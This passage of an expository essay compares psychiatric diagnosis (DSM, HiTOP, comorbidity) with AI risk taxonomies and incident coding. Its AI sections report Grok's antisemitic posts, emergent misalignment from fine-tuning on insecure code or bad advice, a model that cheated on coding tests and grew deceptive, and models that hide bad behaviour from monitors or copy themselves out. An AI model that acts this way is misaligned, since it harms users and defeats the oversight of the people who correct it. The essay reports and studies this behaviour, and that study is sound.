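| Diagnoses | Broad or specific disorders, with their severity | Prolonged grief disorder, PTSD with dissociative symptoms (such as feeling detached from oneself), alcohol use disorder |
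| Features that cross diagnoses | Problems that occur in many disorders | Anxiety |

The extra information could be useful, because a social worker who saw only the three diagnoses would not know that the patient might soon lose an already low income.

But the table doesn't show how the entries are related. The patient may have started drinking to cope with the trauma, or the drinking may be why the job is at risk. A clinician would want to know this before deciding what to treat first. The brain scan adds little to the diagnosis, because people with psychosis can also have an overactive amygdala, and the patient would meet the criteria for PTSD without a scan. The proposal acknowledges that disorders have causes, but in this example the clinician still makes all three diagnoses from symptoms and history.

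The committee acknowledges that little biology is ready to use. Oquendo and colleagues write that it is "very early days" for most biomarkers, biological measurements that help doctors diagnose an illness or choose a treatment. Jonathan Alpert, a vice chair of the committee, says in the podcast that none has been good enough so far except in Alzheimer's disease. He calls the biology domain a "placeholder" for future findings.

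One of the more practical candidates is C-reactive protein, which doctors can measure with a cheap blood test for inflammation. Aftab reports that about 27% of people with depression have raised levels, and they seem to do better on certain other antidepressants than on the usual first choices, such as Prozac. Alpert told WBHM (2026), a public radio station, that they also seem to respond well to anti-inflammatory drugs. Another candidate is a pattern of weak activity in brain regions that control thinking, which researchers found in about 25% of patients with depression. These patients tended to do badly on the usual drugs but benefited from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain.

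*ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a task force that attributed slow progress more to a lack of shared definitions, standards and independent tests than to a shortage of promising signals. A biomarker needs an agreed definition as much as a symptom does, because two hospitals with different thresholds for "raised inflammation" will select different patients.

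### Objections to the proposal

Amador Rivera objects that the new domains add description but leave the diagnoses unchanged. If the blood test for inflammation proves useful in depression, the clinician would record the result in the biology domain, next to the same diagnosis of major depression. He wants a finding like this to change the boundaries of the diagnosis. He works in Bolivia, where specialists are scarce and a cheap test that helps a doctor choose the right drug would be especially valuable.

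Oquendo answers a similar criticism by saying that the boundaries may change later. She hopes that research on biological factors and on symptoms that cross diagnoses will show where they should be. The American Psychiatric Association likewise says that it eventually wants categories grounded in biology. Waiting for this research seems sensible, since a committee that redrew the boundaries of depression now, around a test that researchers are still evaluating, could repeat the mistake that Bullen's contemporaries nearly made. But the same argument could justify waiting indefinitely, and the committee has yet to settle even the criteria for listing a candidate biomarker.

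Aftab supports ending the neutrality about causes but thinks the committee has overlooked important psychological ones. The proposal has no domain for factors such as personality traits or how a person tends to form relationships, although therapists use these to plan treatment. He also wants the manual to explain how the information in each domain should affect treatment. Without that, a clinician could fill in all four domains for the example patient without getting any closer to choosing a treatment.

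Filling them in also takes time. Real Psychiatry says that good psychiatrists already ask about a patient's circumstances, but that many lack the resources to act on the answers. At its author's memory clinic, a nurse documented how well every new patient managed daily activities. This took hours of unpaid work a day, and the clinic eventually closed because of it. The committee acknowledged part of this problem when it found that even short questionnaires may be impractical in many clinics.

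Other specialists disagree about how much weight biology should get. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026), the psychiatrist Eduard Vieta welcomes biomarkers as a step towards more precise treatment, while the psychologist Natalia Martín-María warns that overemphasising them could turn ordinary distress into a medical problem. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) criticises the plans more broadly for neglecting validity.

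### When to define a category by its cause

A cause makes a good definition if every case has it and the people who apply the category can test for it. Schizophrenia has no known cause that every patient shares. General paresis does, but nobody could have shown this reliably before 1913, and Ellery's blood test still gave false positives years later.

Alzheimer's disease is the best recent example of a condition that has come close to this standard. Nitrini reports that as late as the 1970s, most doctors thought hardened arteries caused dementia in old people. A cause-based definition from that time would have been wrong for many patients. *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer’s disease* describes criteria that now define the disease by changes in the brain. Under these criteria, someone with those changes has Alzheimer's even if their memory is fine, and someone with dementia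 may have a different disease.

The experts who wrote the criteria made the change when they did because blood tests had made the brain changes much easier to detect, and regulators had approved drugs that act on the disease itself, so the diagnosis could affect treatment. They still did not present the criteria as a guide for every clinic, because many clinics cannot get the tests.

Symptom-based categories can remain useful after researchers have found biological ones. *Layered classification in Parkinson’s disease* (2026) found that researchers now use biological criteria to choose participants for some studies, but clinicians still rely on criteria based on movement problems. Keeping both kinds of category would have helped in Ellery's case, because anyone could then have compared his patients with general paresis to earlier ones.

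The Association did the opposite with Rett syndrome, a rare condition that mostly affects girls and can look like autism. It removed the syndrome from DSM-5 after researchers traced it to a gene. The Transmitter's *Reclassification of Rett syndrome diagnosis stirs concerns* quotes the revision committee's explanation that the DSM is about behaviour, so a disorder with a specific known cause does not belong in it. Huda Zoghbi, a neurologist who studies the syndrome, asked whether the Association would remove other forms of autism each time someone found the gene responsible.

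Oquendo and colleagues report that some US insurers then stopped paying to treat the psychiatric symptoms of Rett syndrome. The girls still had those symptoms and needed treatment. The Association could have kept the diagnosis in the manual and added the gene to its entry.

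## Recording causes and symptoms in an AI risk taxonomy

People who classify AI risks can avoid the problem with Rett syndrome by recording what happened separately from what caused it. The MIT AI Risk Repository adopted a similar approach after it proved difficult to fit every risk into one list.

### Why the MIT team built two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues wanted to combine the frameworks they had collected into a single classification. Some sorted risks by how, when or why they arise, using broad categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed specific hazards and harms, such as toxic language or leaked personal data, with little information about their causes.

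Suppose a careless developer releases a chatbot that insults its users. In a merged list, this case would belong under both "dangerous AI by mistake" and "toxic language", and a rater would have no good reason to prefer either. The team therefore built one taxonomy for causes and another for hazards and harms, so that a rater could choose a label from each.

For each taxonomy, the team started with an existing one, tried to sort risks with it and changed the categories when risks did not fit. The Causal Taxonomy began as a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. After three rounds of changes, it asked three questions:

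| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action caused the risk? | Human, AI, Other |
| Intent: was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, Unintentional, Other |
| Timing: when did the risk occur? | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment, Other |

"Other" covers unclear cases and cases that fit both of the main answers. In the 2025 version of the database, the most common combination was a human acting intentionally after deployment (18% of risks), followed by an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment (15%).

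The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 list that grouped risks from language models into six areas. Many risks in the database did not fit any of these, so the team added a seventh domain for safety failures and limitations, along with several new subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
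| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
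| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

A rater needs to know the cause to choose between domains 3 and 4. A false news story belongs in domain 3 if a model produced it inadvertently, but in domain 4 if a propagandist asked for it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation could fit both.

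### Three senses of "cause"

A Palestinian man once posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Someone who asks what caused the arrest could mean any of three things:

- Who was responsible? Facebook provided the translation, and the police acted on it.
- What technical mechanism failed? The translation model had probably learned from too little Arabic text of the right kind.
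- What conditions made the failure likely? Arabic has many dialects, Facebook had recently switched to a new translation method, and the police apparently relied on the result.

The answers lead to different remedies. A court could order compensation, an engineer could collect more Arabic text, and a police chief could require an Arabic speaker to check translations before an arrest.

The Causal Taxonomy mainly covers responsibility. A rater would probably label the Facebook case "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", and could use the same labels for a driverless car that hit a cyclist. An engineer or a police chief would not learn from these labels what to change.

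The labels are even less informative for real incidents than for possible risks. Of 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database with automatically generated MIT labels, 958 are labelled "post-deployment", so the timing label barely distinguishes one incident from another. This is unsurprising, since journalists seldom hear about a failure before release.

When an incident is labelled both "AI" and "intentional", a reader can't tell whether the system was pursuing a goal or its makers were. This affects at least 127 incidents, because 416 are labelled "intentional" but only 289 list the entity as "human" or "other".

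*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) criticises the entity labels for not separating developers from the companies and governments that use their systems. It analyses 202 privacy and ethical incidents and attributes many of them to poor decisions by organisations and failures to comply with the law, which retraining a model can't fix.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues also found the MIT causes too coarse. They read reports of 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and identified 14 "failure modes" in their design, development, release and use. Problems with use came up 301 times, including 198 cases of malicious use, and problems with development came up 118 times.

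They allowed several failure modes per incident, which is sensible because many harms need more than one. In some of their cases, a chatbot invented information and someone presented it in court without checking. The developer could make the chatbot invent information less often, and the court could penalise people who fail to check, but a record limited to one cause would support only one of these remedies.

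### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

Raters who want to record the technical mechanism can use the AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, explain how it works with the Facebook case:

1. The rater reads the news reports and records the system's goal, which is translation.
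2. The rater looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. With help from those incidents and from technical experts, the rater works out how the system was probably built. Here the likely answer is a neural network.
4. The rater uses all of this to infer the likely failure causes, such as limited training data.

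The rater marks each label as "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely. The rater also attaches the passage that supports the label and can add a comment explaining the reasoning.

Expert raters tried this on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and marked 51% of their labels as only potential. That figure appears to include goals, which are nearly always known, so the raters were probably less sure of the causes than of their labels overall. If they were sure of every goal, they were sure of only about 39% of the methods and failure causes.

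Marking doubtful causes as doubtful would have been useful in 1907, when some doctors blamed general paresis on the wrong bacterium. If one rater wrongly blames a translation error on limited training data, later raters who look up similar incidents may copy the guess until it looks like a well-established pattern.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by what people could do about them. It covers harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, but its four risk areas also apply to smaller harms.

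| Area | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Restrict access, monitor use, train the model to refuse |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Supervise training better, then monitor the system and limit its permissions in case training fails |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Test the system, release it in stages, check its actions |
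| Structural risks | Harm comes from how people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Develop new norms and institutions |

These categories are based on causes, so a developer who knows which one a failure falls under knows roughly where to start. A rater may find them much harder to apply. When a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a drug, the failure is a mistake if the model didn't know the dose was wrong and misalignment if it did. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" very broadly, to include a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. The rater can't tell which category applies by reading the chatbot's answer.

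Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are "not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. That would be both misalignment and misuse, and Shah and colleagues would use remedies for both.

### Coding one incident: Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

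According to xAI, an update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored old instructions. The company experimented with them and traced Grok's echoing of extremist posts, which it should have refused to do, to three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

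If a rater accepted this account, the labels and the remedies they suggest might look like this:

| Scheme | Likely label | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | Exposure to toxic content | Delete the posts and filter new ones |
| MIT Causal Taxonomy | Human or AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Make xAI answer for the harm and monitor Grok after release |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | A failure cause such as "outdated instructions" | Remove the three lines |
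| DeepMind's risk areas | Mistake, perhaps with some misuse | Try updates on a few users first and block people who provoke the chatbot |

The entity is ambiguous because Grok wrote the posts but people wrote the instructions. Both answers fit the MIT definitions, which count generating harmful content as an action by the AI and a poor choice of training data as an action by humans.

A filter could have blocked many of the posts before anyone knew the cause. But Grok would still have had the old instructions and might have echoed extremists in words the filter missed. Removing the three lines deals with the instructions but does not explain how an update put them into a live product without anyone noticing. To prevent this from happening again, xAI would need to change how it reviews updates.

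There are also reasons to doubt that xAI's account is complete. Engadget reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which a tendency to echo users does not obviously explain. Musk had already said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the blame on users. A company has an interest in which cause a rater records, so the rater should also note who supplied it.

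### The case for recording symptoms

Outsiders seldom get an explanation as detailed as xAI's. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found that developers and the organisations using their systems disclosed few incidents themselves. Li and colleagues say they often could not infer from the available information what had caused a harm. Descriptions of possible risks are often vague about causes too. In the MIT database, the intent is "Other" for 31% of risks, either because the original author did not specify it or because the risk could arise both intentionally and unintentionally.

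The people harmed may not need to know the technical cause either. In most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, the victims were not using the AI system. A woman who finds her face in a pornographic deepfake needs someone to take it down, whichever model produced it. A regulator might care which model it was, since Li and colleagues found that the "nudification" tools they could identify all relied on openly available models. But the victim should not have to wait for that investigation before anyone records the harm.

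### The case for recording causes

The same behaviour can need different repairs, as with the wrong drug dose in the background section. Another chatbot might post the same antisemitic replies as Grok because it learned them from its training data or because a hacker had rewritten its instructions, and xAI's fix of deleting three lines would not work in either case.

A model that recognises a test could also behave well during it and badly afterwards, and testers who recorded only behaviour would miss the problem. Shah and colleagues warn that developers can make this worse by training the model on a monitor's verdicts, because it may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Testers who know a likely cause can look for it directly, in the training data or inside the model.

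### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have tested how much a cause can explain by creating one on purpose. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (gave finished models extra training) on computer code with security flaws. The models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this did not happen when Betley's team used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the code's apparent purpose also mattered.

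Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on one set of answers at a time. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour, and used another model to judge whether the answers were malicious, illegal or unethical.

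OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training a model on incorrect advice in any of the fields tested made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. For example, when a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance was asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

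If a rater saw only the answers of models trained on bad data, they might sort those answers into several MIT subdomains, such as toxic content, false information and AI pursuing its own goals. Doctors once faced a similar problem with the varied symptoms of general paresis. An engineer who knew about the bad training data could look for one fix instead of several.

#### The "toxic persona" feature

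To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behavior changed. They eventually focused on ten.

The most powerful of the ten was usually active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it made the misaligned models behave better, with a much larger improvement in the model trained on insecure code than in the one trained on bad legal advice.

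The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main test. Its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

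These results show that a model can pass a behavioural test while something measurable has gone wrong inside it, much as a person can have the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease but still have a normal memory. They do not show that the models recognised the test.

#### Reversing the misalignment

Wang and colleagues further trained the model they had trained on insecure code, this time on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to almost zero. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, with a score of 0.5%.

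However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had mostly removed the wider symptoms but left more of the original fault. A tester who checked only for malicious answers would have thought both models were repaired.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes another possible repair. It examines features that had become *less* active after the bad training. The researchers associated the most important one with the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. An engineer could therefore weaken the toxic persona or restore the helpful one, which nobody could have learned from the malicious answers alone.

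#### Limits and a replication

Wang and colleagues point out that their task was relatively easy. They already knew which behaviour to look for, they could produce it reliably, and they could compare the same model before and after a short period of training. An engineer investigating a new kind of failure may have none of these advantages.

The toxic persona feature does not explain all of the misbehavior either. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce the model's accuracy, while strengthening a feature related to sarcasm did reduce accuracy. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in somewhat different ways.

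In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, but found the effect less robust than earlier researchers had claimed. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent the second round of risky advice from bringing it back.

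Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They also tracked changes in the small set of numbers that fine-tuning had adjusted. Earlier researchers had linked sudden changes in these numbers to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that the changes did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

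The experiments used one model and mainly one kind of advice, and they did not test OpenAI's persona features, so the findings about those features still stand. But the result is a good reason to be careful about naming a cause, because the explanation that safe advice cured the model looked convincing until someone checked the length of the answers.

### A record format

A record for an AI incident or a failed test should have separate fields for the observed behaviour, the harm, the suspected cause, the evidence for that cause and the rater's confidence in it. The Grok case shows why. On 10 July, before xAI published its explanation, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a different set of instructions. xAI had updated these publicly the previous weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. A rater who filled in the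 form that day could have revised it after xAI's statement on 11 July:

| Field | Entry on 10 July | Entry after xAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Grok posts antisemitic replies and praises Hitler | No change |
| Harm | People on X see antisemitic abuse | No change |
| Suspected cause | The new public instruction, perhaps with Grok's training and source material | An update that brought back old instructions, especially three lines |
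| Evidence for the cause | The posts began soon after the public change | xAI's experiments with the instructions |
| Confidence | Low | Medium |

As with the axes of DSM-III, the description of the problem stays the same when the theory about its cause changes. A researcher counting antisemitic outputs in 2025 would get the same total whichever cause was recorded.

A taxonomy should describe the observed behaviour without assuming a cause. "The chatbot cited a court case that does not exist" is better than "the chatbot lied", which assumes that the model knew the truth.

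The harm field should separate harm that happened from harm that might have happened. When reports did not say whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. That is a reasonable way to study risk, but someone counting actual harms would need to leave the case out.

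Raters should be able to record several suspected causes, and should say whether each one concerns responsibility, a technical mechanism or the surrounding conditions. For Grok, a rater could add weak checks on updates as a surrounding condition and mark it as low confidence.

Confidence should depend on the evidence, so that two raters with the same evidence give the same rating. A simple rule might be:

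- High: someone changed the suspected cause, the behaviour changed too, and an independent group got the same result.
- Medium: one group with access to the system did this, or its records show the fault.
- Low: the rater inferred the cause from timing or from similar incidents.
- Unknown: there is no useful evidence.

By this rule, bad training data is a high-confidence cause of emergent misalignment, because several groups have reproduced the effect. The explanation for Grok's behavior gets a medium rating, because it depends on xAI's own experiments.

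Investigating causes takes time. Pittaras and McGregor's raters needed three to five minutes per incident when suitable labels already existed, and 20 to 30 minutes when they had to create new ones. A small team could record the behaviour and harm for every incident, and investigate the cause only when someone can act on it. For the other incidents, the team should enter "unknown" and leave the field open for anyone who later finds evidence.

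## Deciding how finely to split

Someone classifying chatbot replies could put every bad one under "harmful output", or split them into hundreds of categories, with one for insults about religion and another for insults about nationality. Raters would rarely disagree about the broad label, but an engineer couldn't tell from it whether to work on insults or on leaked phone numbers. With hundreds of narrow labels, several may fit the same reply, and most will have too few cases to show a trend.

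Psychiatric diagnoses have been both too broad and too finely split. The diagnosis of depression covers patients who have little in common, yet many of them also meet the criteria for two or three other disorders.

### How different two depressed patients can be

The DSM lists nine symptoms of a major depressive episode:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in appetite or weight
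4. sleeping too little or too much
5. being restless or slowed down
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. trouble concentrating or making decisions
9. thoughts of death or suicide

A diagnosis requires at least five of these symptoms for at least two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. Psychiatrists call such criteria polythetic, meaning that patients can meet them with different combinations of the listed symptoms.

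There are 126 ways to have exactly five of nine symptoms, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine, for a total of 256. Combinations that include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest don't qualify. There are 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 of these, because they must draw five, six or seven symptoms from the other seven. That leaves 227 ways to qualify.

Any two patients must share at least one item on the list, since each has at least five of the nine, but they may have no symptom in common. One woman might be sad, restless and guilty, with little appetite and insomnia. Another might have lost interest in everything, sleep twelve hours a night, and be exhausted, indecisive and suicidal. They share only the sleep item, which covers both insomnia and sleeping too much.

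Most of the 227 combinations occur in real patients. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) cites a study by Zimmerman and colleagues that found 170 of them among 1,566 outpatients. If researchers count symptoms more finely, for example by treating insomnia and oversleeping as two symptoms, there are up to 10,377 ways to qualify for the diagnosis.

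Fried and Nesse's *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* used a finer count, with 4,096 possible symptom combinations, and found 1,030 of them in 3,703 patients. Nearly half occurred in only one patient each, and the most common occurred in only 1.8% of patients. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* attributes the lack of progress partly to researchers lumping all these patients together. If a drug helped only patients who were restless and couldn't sleep, it might look useless in a trial that included everyone with the diagnosis.

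But a count of combinations can exaggerate the variety, because some are much more common than others. *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations* (Spiller, Duek and colleagues, 2024) examined data on 155,474 people across depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Depending on the condition, the most common 1% of combinations accounted for between 33% and 79% of people. According to the National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders*, the depression data contained 222 combinations, and the ten most common covered 55% of patients.

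Spiller's team used a nine-item depression questionnaire, so some of the difference from Fried and Nesse's result probably comes from counting symptoms more coarsely. Most of the data also came from US veterans. A researcher could still reasonably start with the ten common patterns, as long as nobody assumes that the results apply to the other 45% of patients.

### When a subtype doesn't help

The DSM lets clinicians add "specifiers" to a diagnosis of depression, partly to identify groups of patients who are more alike. A patient with melancholic depression, for instance, takes no pleasure in anything or doesn't cheer up at good news. The patient must also have at least three of six other signs, such as waking too early or feeling worst in the morning.

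Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues tested whether this works in 2,496 patients with depression, of whom 1,053 met the melancholic criteria. These 1,053 patients had 646 different combinations of symptoms, or 0.61 per patient. The other 1,443 had 891, or 0.62 per patient, so the melancholic group was about as mixed as the rest.

One reason is that the specifier has its own list of symptoms and requires a minimum number of them, so it adds new ways for patients to differ. The criteria allow at least 10,999 symptom combinations for melancholic depression, compared with 227 for depression. But the researchers also compared the groups on the ordinary depression symptoms alone and still found no significant difference.

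A subtype can be useful even if its members' symptoms vary, as long as they respond to the same treatment. Early studies suggested that "atypical" depression, in which patients can still cheer up and often sleep or eat too much, was such a subtype, but later studies did not confirm this.

### Comorbidity

Psychiatrists call it comorbidity when one patient has two or more diagnoses. Nordgaard, Nielsen and colleagues point out in *Psychiatric comorbidity* (2023) that the term doesn't appear in DSM-III but appears more than 600 times in DSM-5. About 45% of people with a diagnosis meet the criteria for more than one, according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*.

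The rate varies a lot between disorders. *Co-occurring mental and substance use disorders in Australia 2020–2022* identifies six disorders, including depression, panic disorder and bipolar disorder, for which 51% to 81% of people had at least two other disorders. Half of the people with alcohol use disorder had no other disorder in the past year.

Some of this overlap comes from the criteria. A diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder requires long-lasting worry and at least three of six symptoms, such as fatigue, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. A depressed patient with those three symptoms needs only the worry to meet these criteria. In *The Small World of Psychopathology*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) mapped such links across DSM-IV and found that disorders joined by short chains of shared symptoms also tended to occur together in surveys.

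#### Separate illnesses or one illness in pieces

Nordgaard and colleagues describe three kinds of comorbidity proposed by the psychiatrist Michael First:

- **True:** the patient has two distinct illnesses, as when someone with lung cancer also has a bleeding ulcer.
- **Artifactual:** the manual has cut one condition into several narrow diagnoses.
- **Spurious:** the manual allows a pair of diagnoses that it shouldn't, such as autism and Asperger's disorder.

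Michael First thinks most psychiatric comorbidity is an artifact of the classification system. In one of Nordgaard's examples, doctors diagnosed a man with schizophrenia at 22 and added ADHD at 28 because he was restless and couldn't concentrate. Schizophrenia often causes both problems, but the second diagnosis could lead a doctor to prescribe stimulants, which might make his psychosis worse.

Nordgaard and colleagues want a stricter hierarchy, in which clinicians add a second diagnosis only for problems that the first can't explain. This would reduce the number of diagnoses but could hide useful information. In the Hong Kong survey *Prevalence, persistence, and severity of 12-month and 30-day DSM-5 disorders*, 19% of people with one disorder were severely ill, compared with 39% of those with two and 50% of those with three or more.

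That result doesn't show that the extra disorders were separate illnesses. Someone who is very ill with a single condition will probably have more symptoms, and so meet the criteria for more disorders. Borsboom and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that symptoms affect each other. A man who can't sleep becomes tired, then can't concentrate and starts to worry about his job. He now has symptoms of both depression and anxiety, but it would be a mistake to look for two diseases, or for one hidden disease behind both.

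Comorbidity also depends on how often problems actually occur together. In one analysis in *Psychiatric comorbidity: fact or artifact?*, 1,187 people had experienced at least one of four problems: obsessions, compulsions, manic mood and drug use. Most reported only drug use, and several combinations hardly ever occurred. A manual with separate diagnoses for obsessions and drug use would produce little comorbidity in this group, because few people had both. Frequent overlap between two categories is therefore a good reason to check whether they need to be separate, but it isn't enough to show that they should be merged.

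### HiTOP

Some researchers would rather derive the categories from data. To build the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), they measure symptoms in many people and use statistics to find which symptoms tend to occur together. Those symptoms form narrow groups, and groups that occur together form broader ones. "Distress" and "fear", for example, are separate groups within a broad "internalizing" spectrum, which covers problems such as depression and anxiety. An "externalizing" spectrum covers problems such as drug use and antisocial behaviour.

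In HiTOP, a patient gets a score at each level of the hierarchy. Someone who is sad, anxious and afraid of crowds might have three DSM diagnoses. In HiTOP, they would have a high internalizing score, with more detailed scores for distress and fear underneath. The internalizing score captures the overlap that looks like comorbidity in the DSM.

The broadest groups have good support. *Examining the Dynamic Structure of Daily Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* describes the internalizing and externalizing spectra as well replicated in adults, and Aftab writes in Psychiatric Times that HiTOP's spectra are more stable than DSM categories. Many individual DSM disorders have weaker support. *Reconstructing Psychopathology* (2025) regrouped the symptoms in DSM-5 and found that some disorders held together while others were very mixed. In a commentary on that study, *DSM Disorders Disappear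 in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms*, Aftab notes that many familiar disorders either broke into smaller groups or merged into larger ones.

Nordgaard and colleagues suspect that the way researchers collect data favours systems like HiTOP. Many studies ignore the DSM or ICD rules about when one diagnosis excludes another. Psychosis and anxiety will look more closely linked than they should if a study also records panic disorder in a man whose panic attacks are part of his schizophrenia.

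Scores also pose a practical problem for clinicians, because a doctor still needs a cut-off to decide whether to prescribe a drug. Symptoms that occur together need not have the same cause, and statistical grouping can separate symptoms that do. A statistician with data from a 19th-century asylum might have grouped the mania of general paresis with mood problems and its slurred speech with movement disorders, although one infection caused both.

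Aftab would put HiTOP in the DSM's appendix, where clinicians could use it alongside the usual diagnoses. Fried (2026) similarly argues that no single system will suit clinicians, researchers and policymakers equally well.

Researchers have had trouble applying a similar method to AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from news articles. When they grouped these automatically, the groups reflected what people were using AI for, and each contained several kinds of harm, so they labelled each effect by type instead. Because statistical methods can find groups in almost any data, someone still has to check whether the groups are the ones the user needs.

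### Broad and specific diagnoses in the 2026 proposal

The DSM committee's plan in *The Future of DSM* (Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026) would let clinicians use a "major category", such as psychosis, when they have little information and a specific diagnosis when they have enough.

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department hearing voices and too confused to answer questions. He might have schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a bad reaction to a drug. The doctor could record "psychosis" and how severe it is, and a colleague could later replace that label with a specific diagnosis after talking to the man and his family. Under the present system, the doctor might have to guess or use a label such as "unspecified psychosis".

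Clinicians already use vague labels often. In *Should our major classifications of mental disorders be revised?*, Goldberg (2018) lists the increasing use of "not elsewhere classified" as one of the main problems with the DSM and ICD. Aftab welcomes the major categories but worries that they will become the new "unspecified", because the committee expects to reuse the existing codes. He thinks "unspecified" suggests a second-rate diagnosis and wants to keep it out of the new names.

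It would also help if clinicians recorded why they stopped at the broad level. If they didn't have enough information yet, a colleague would know to keep asking questions. If they had done a full assessment and no specific diagnosis fit, the manual's editors would know that a category may be missing.

### How finely AI taxonomies split

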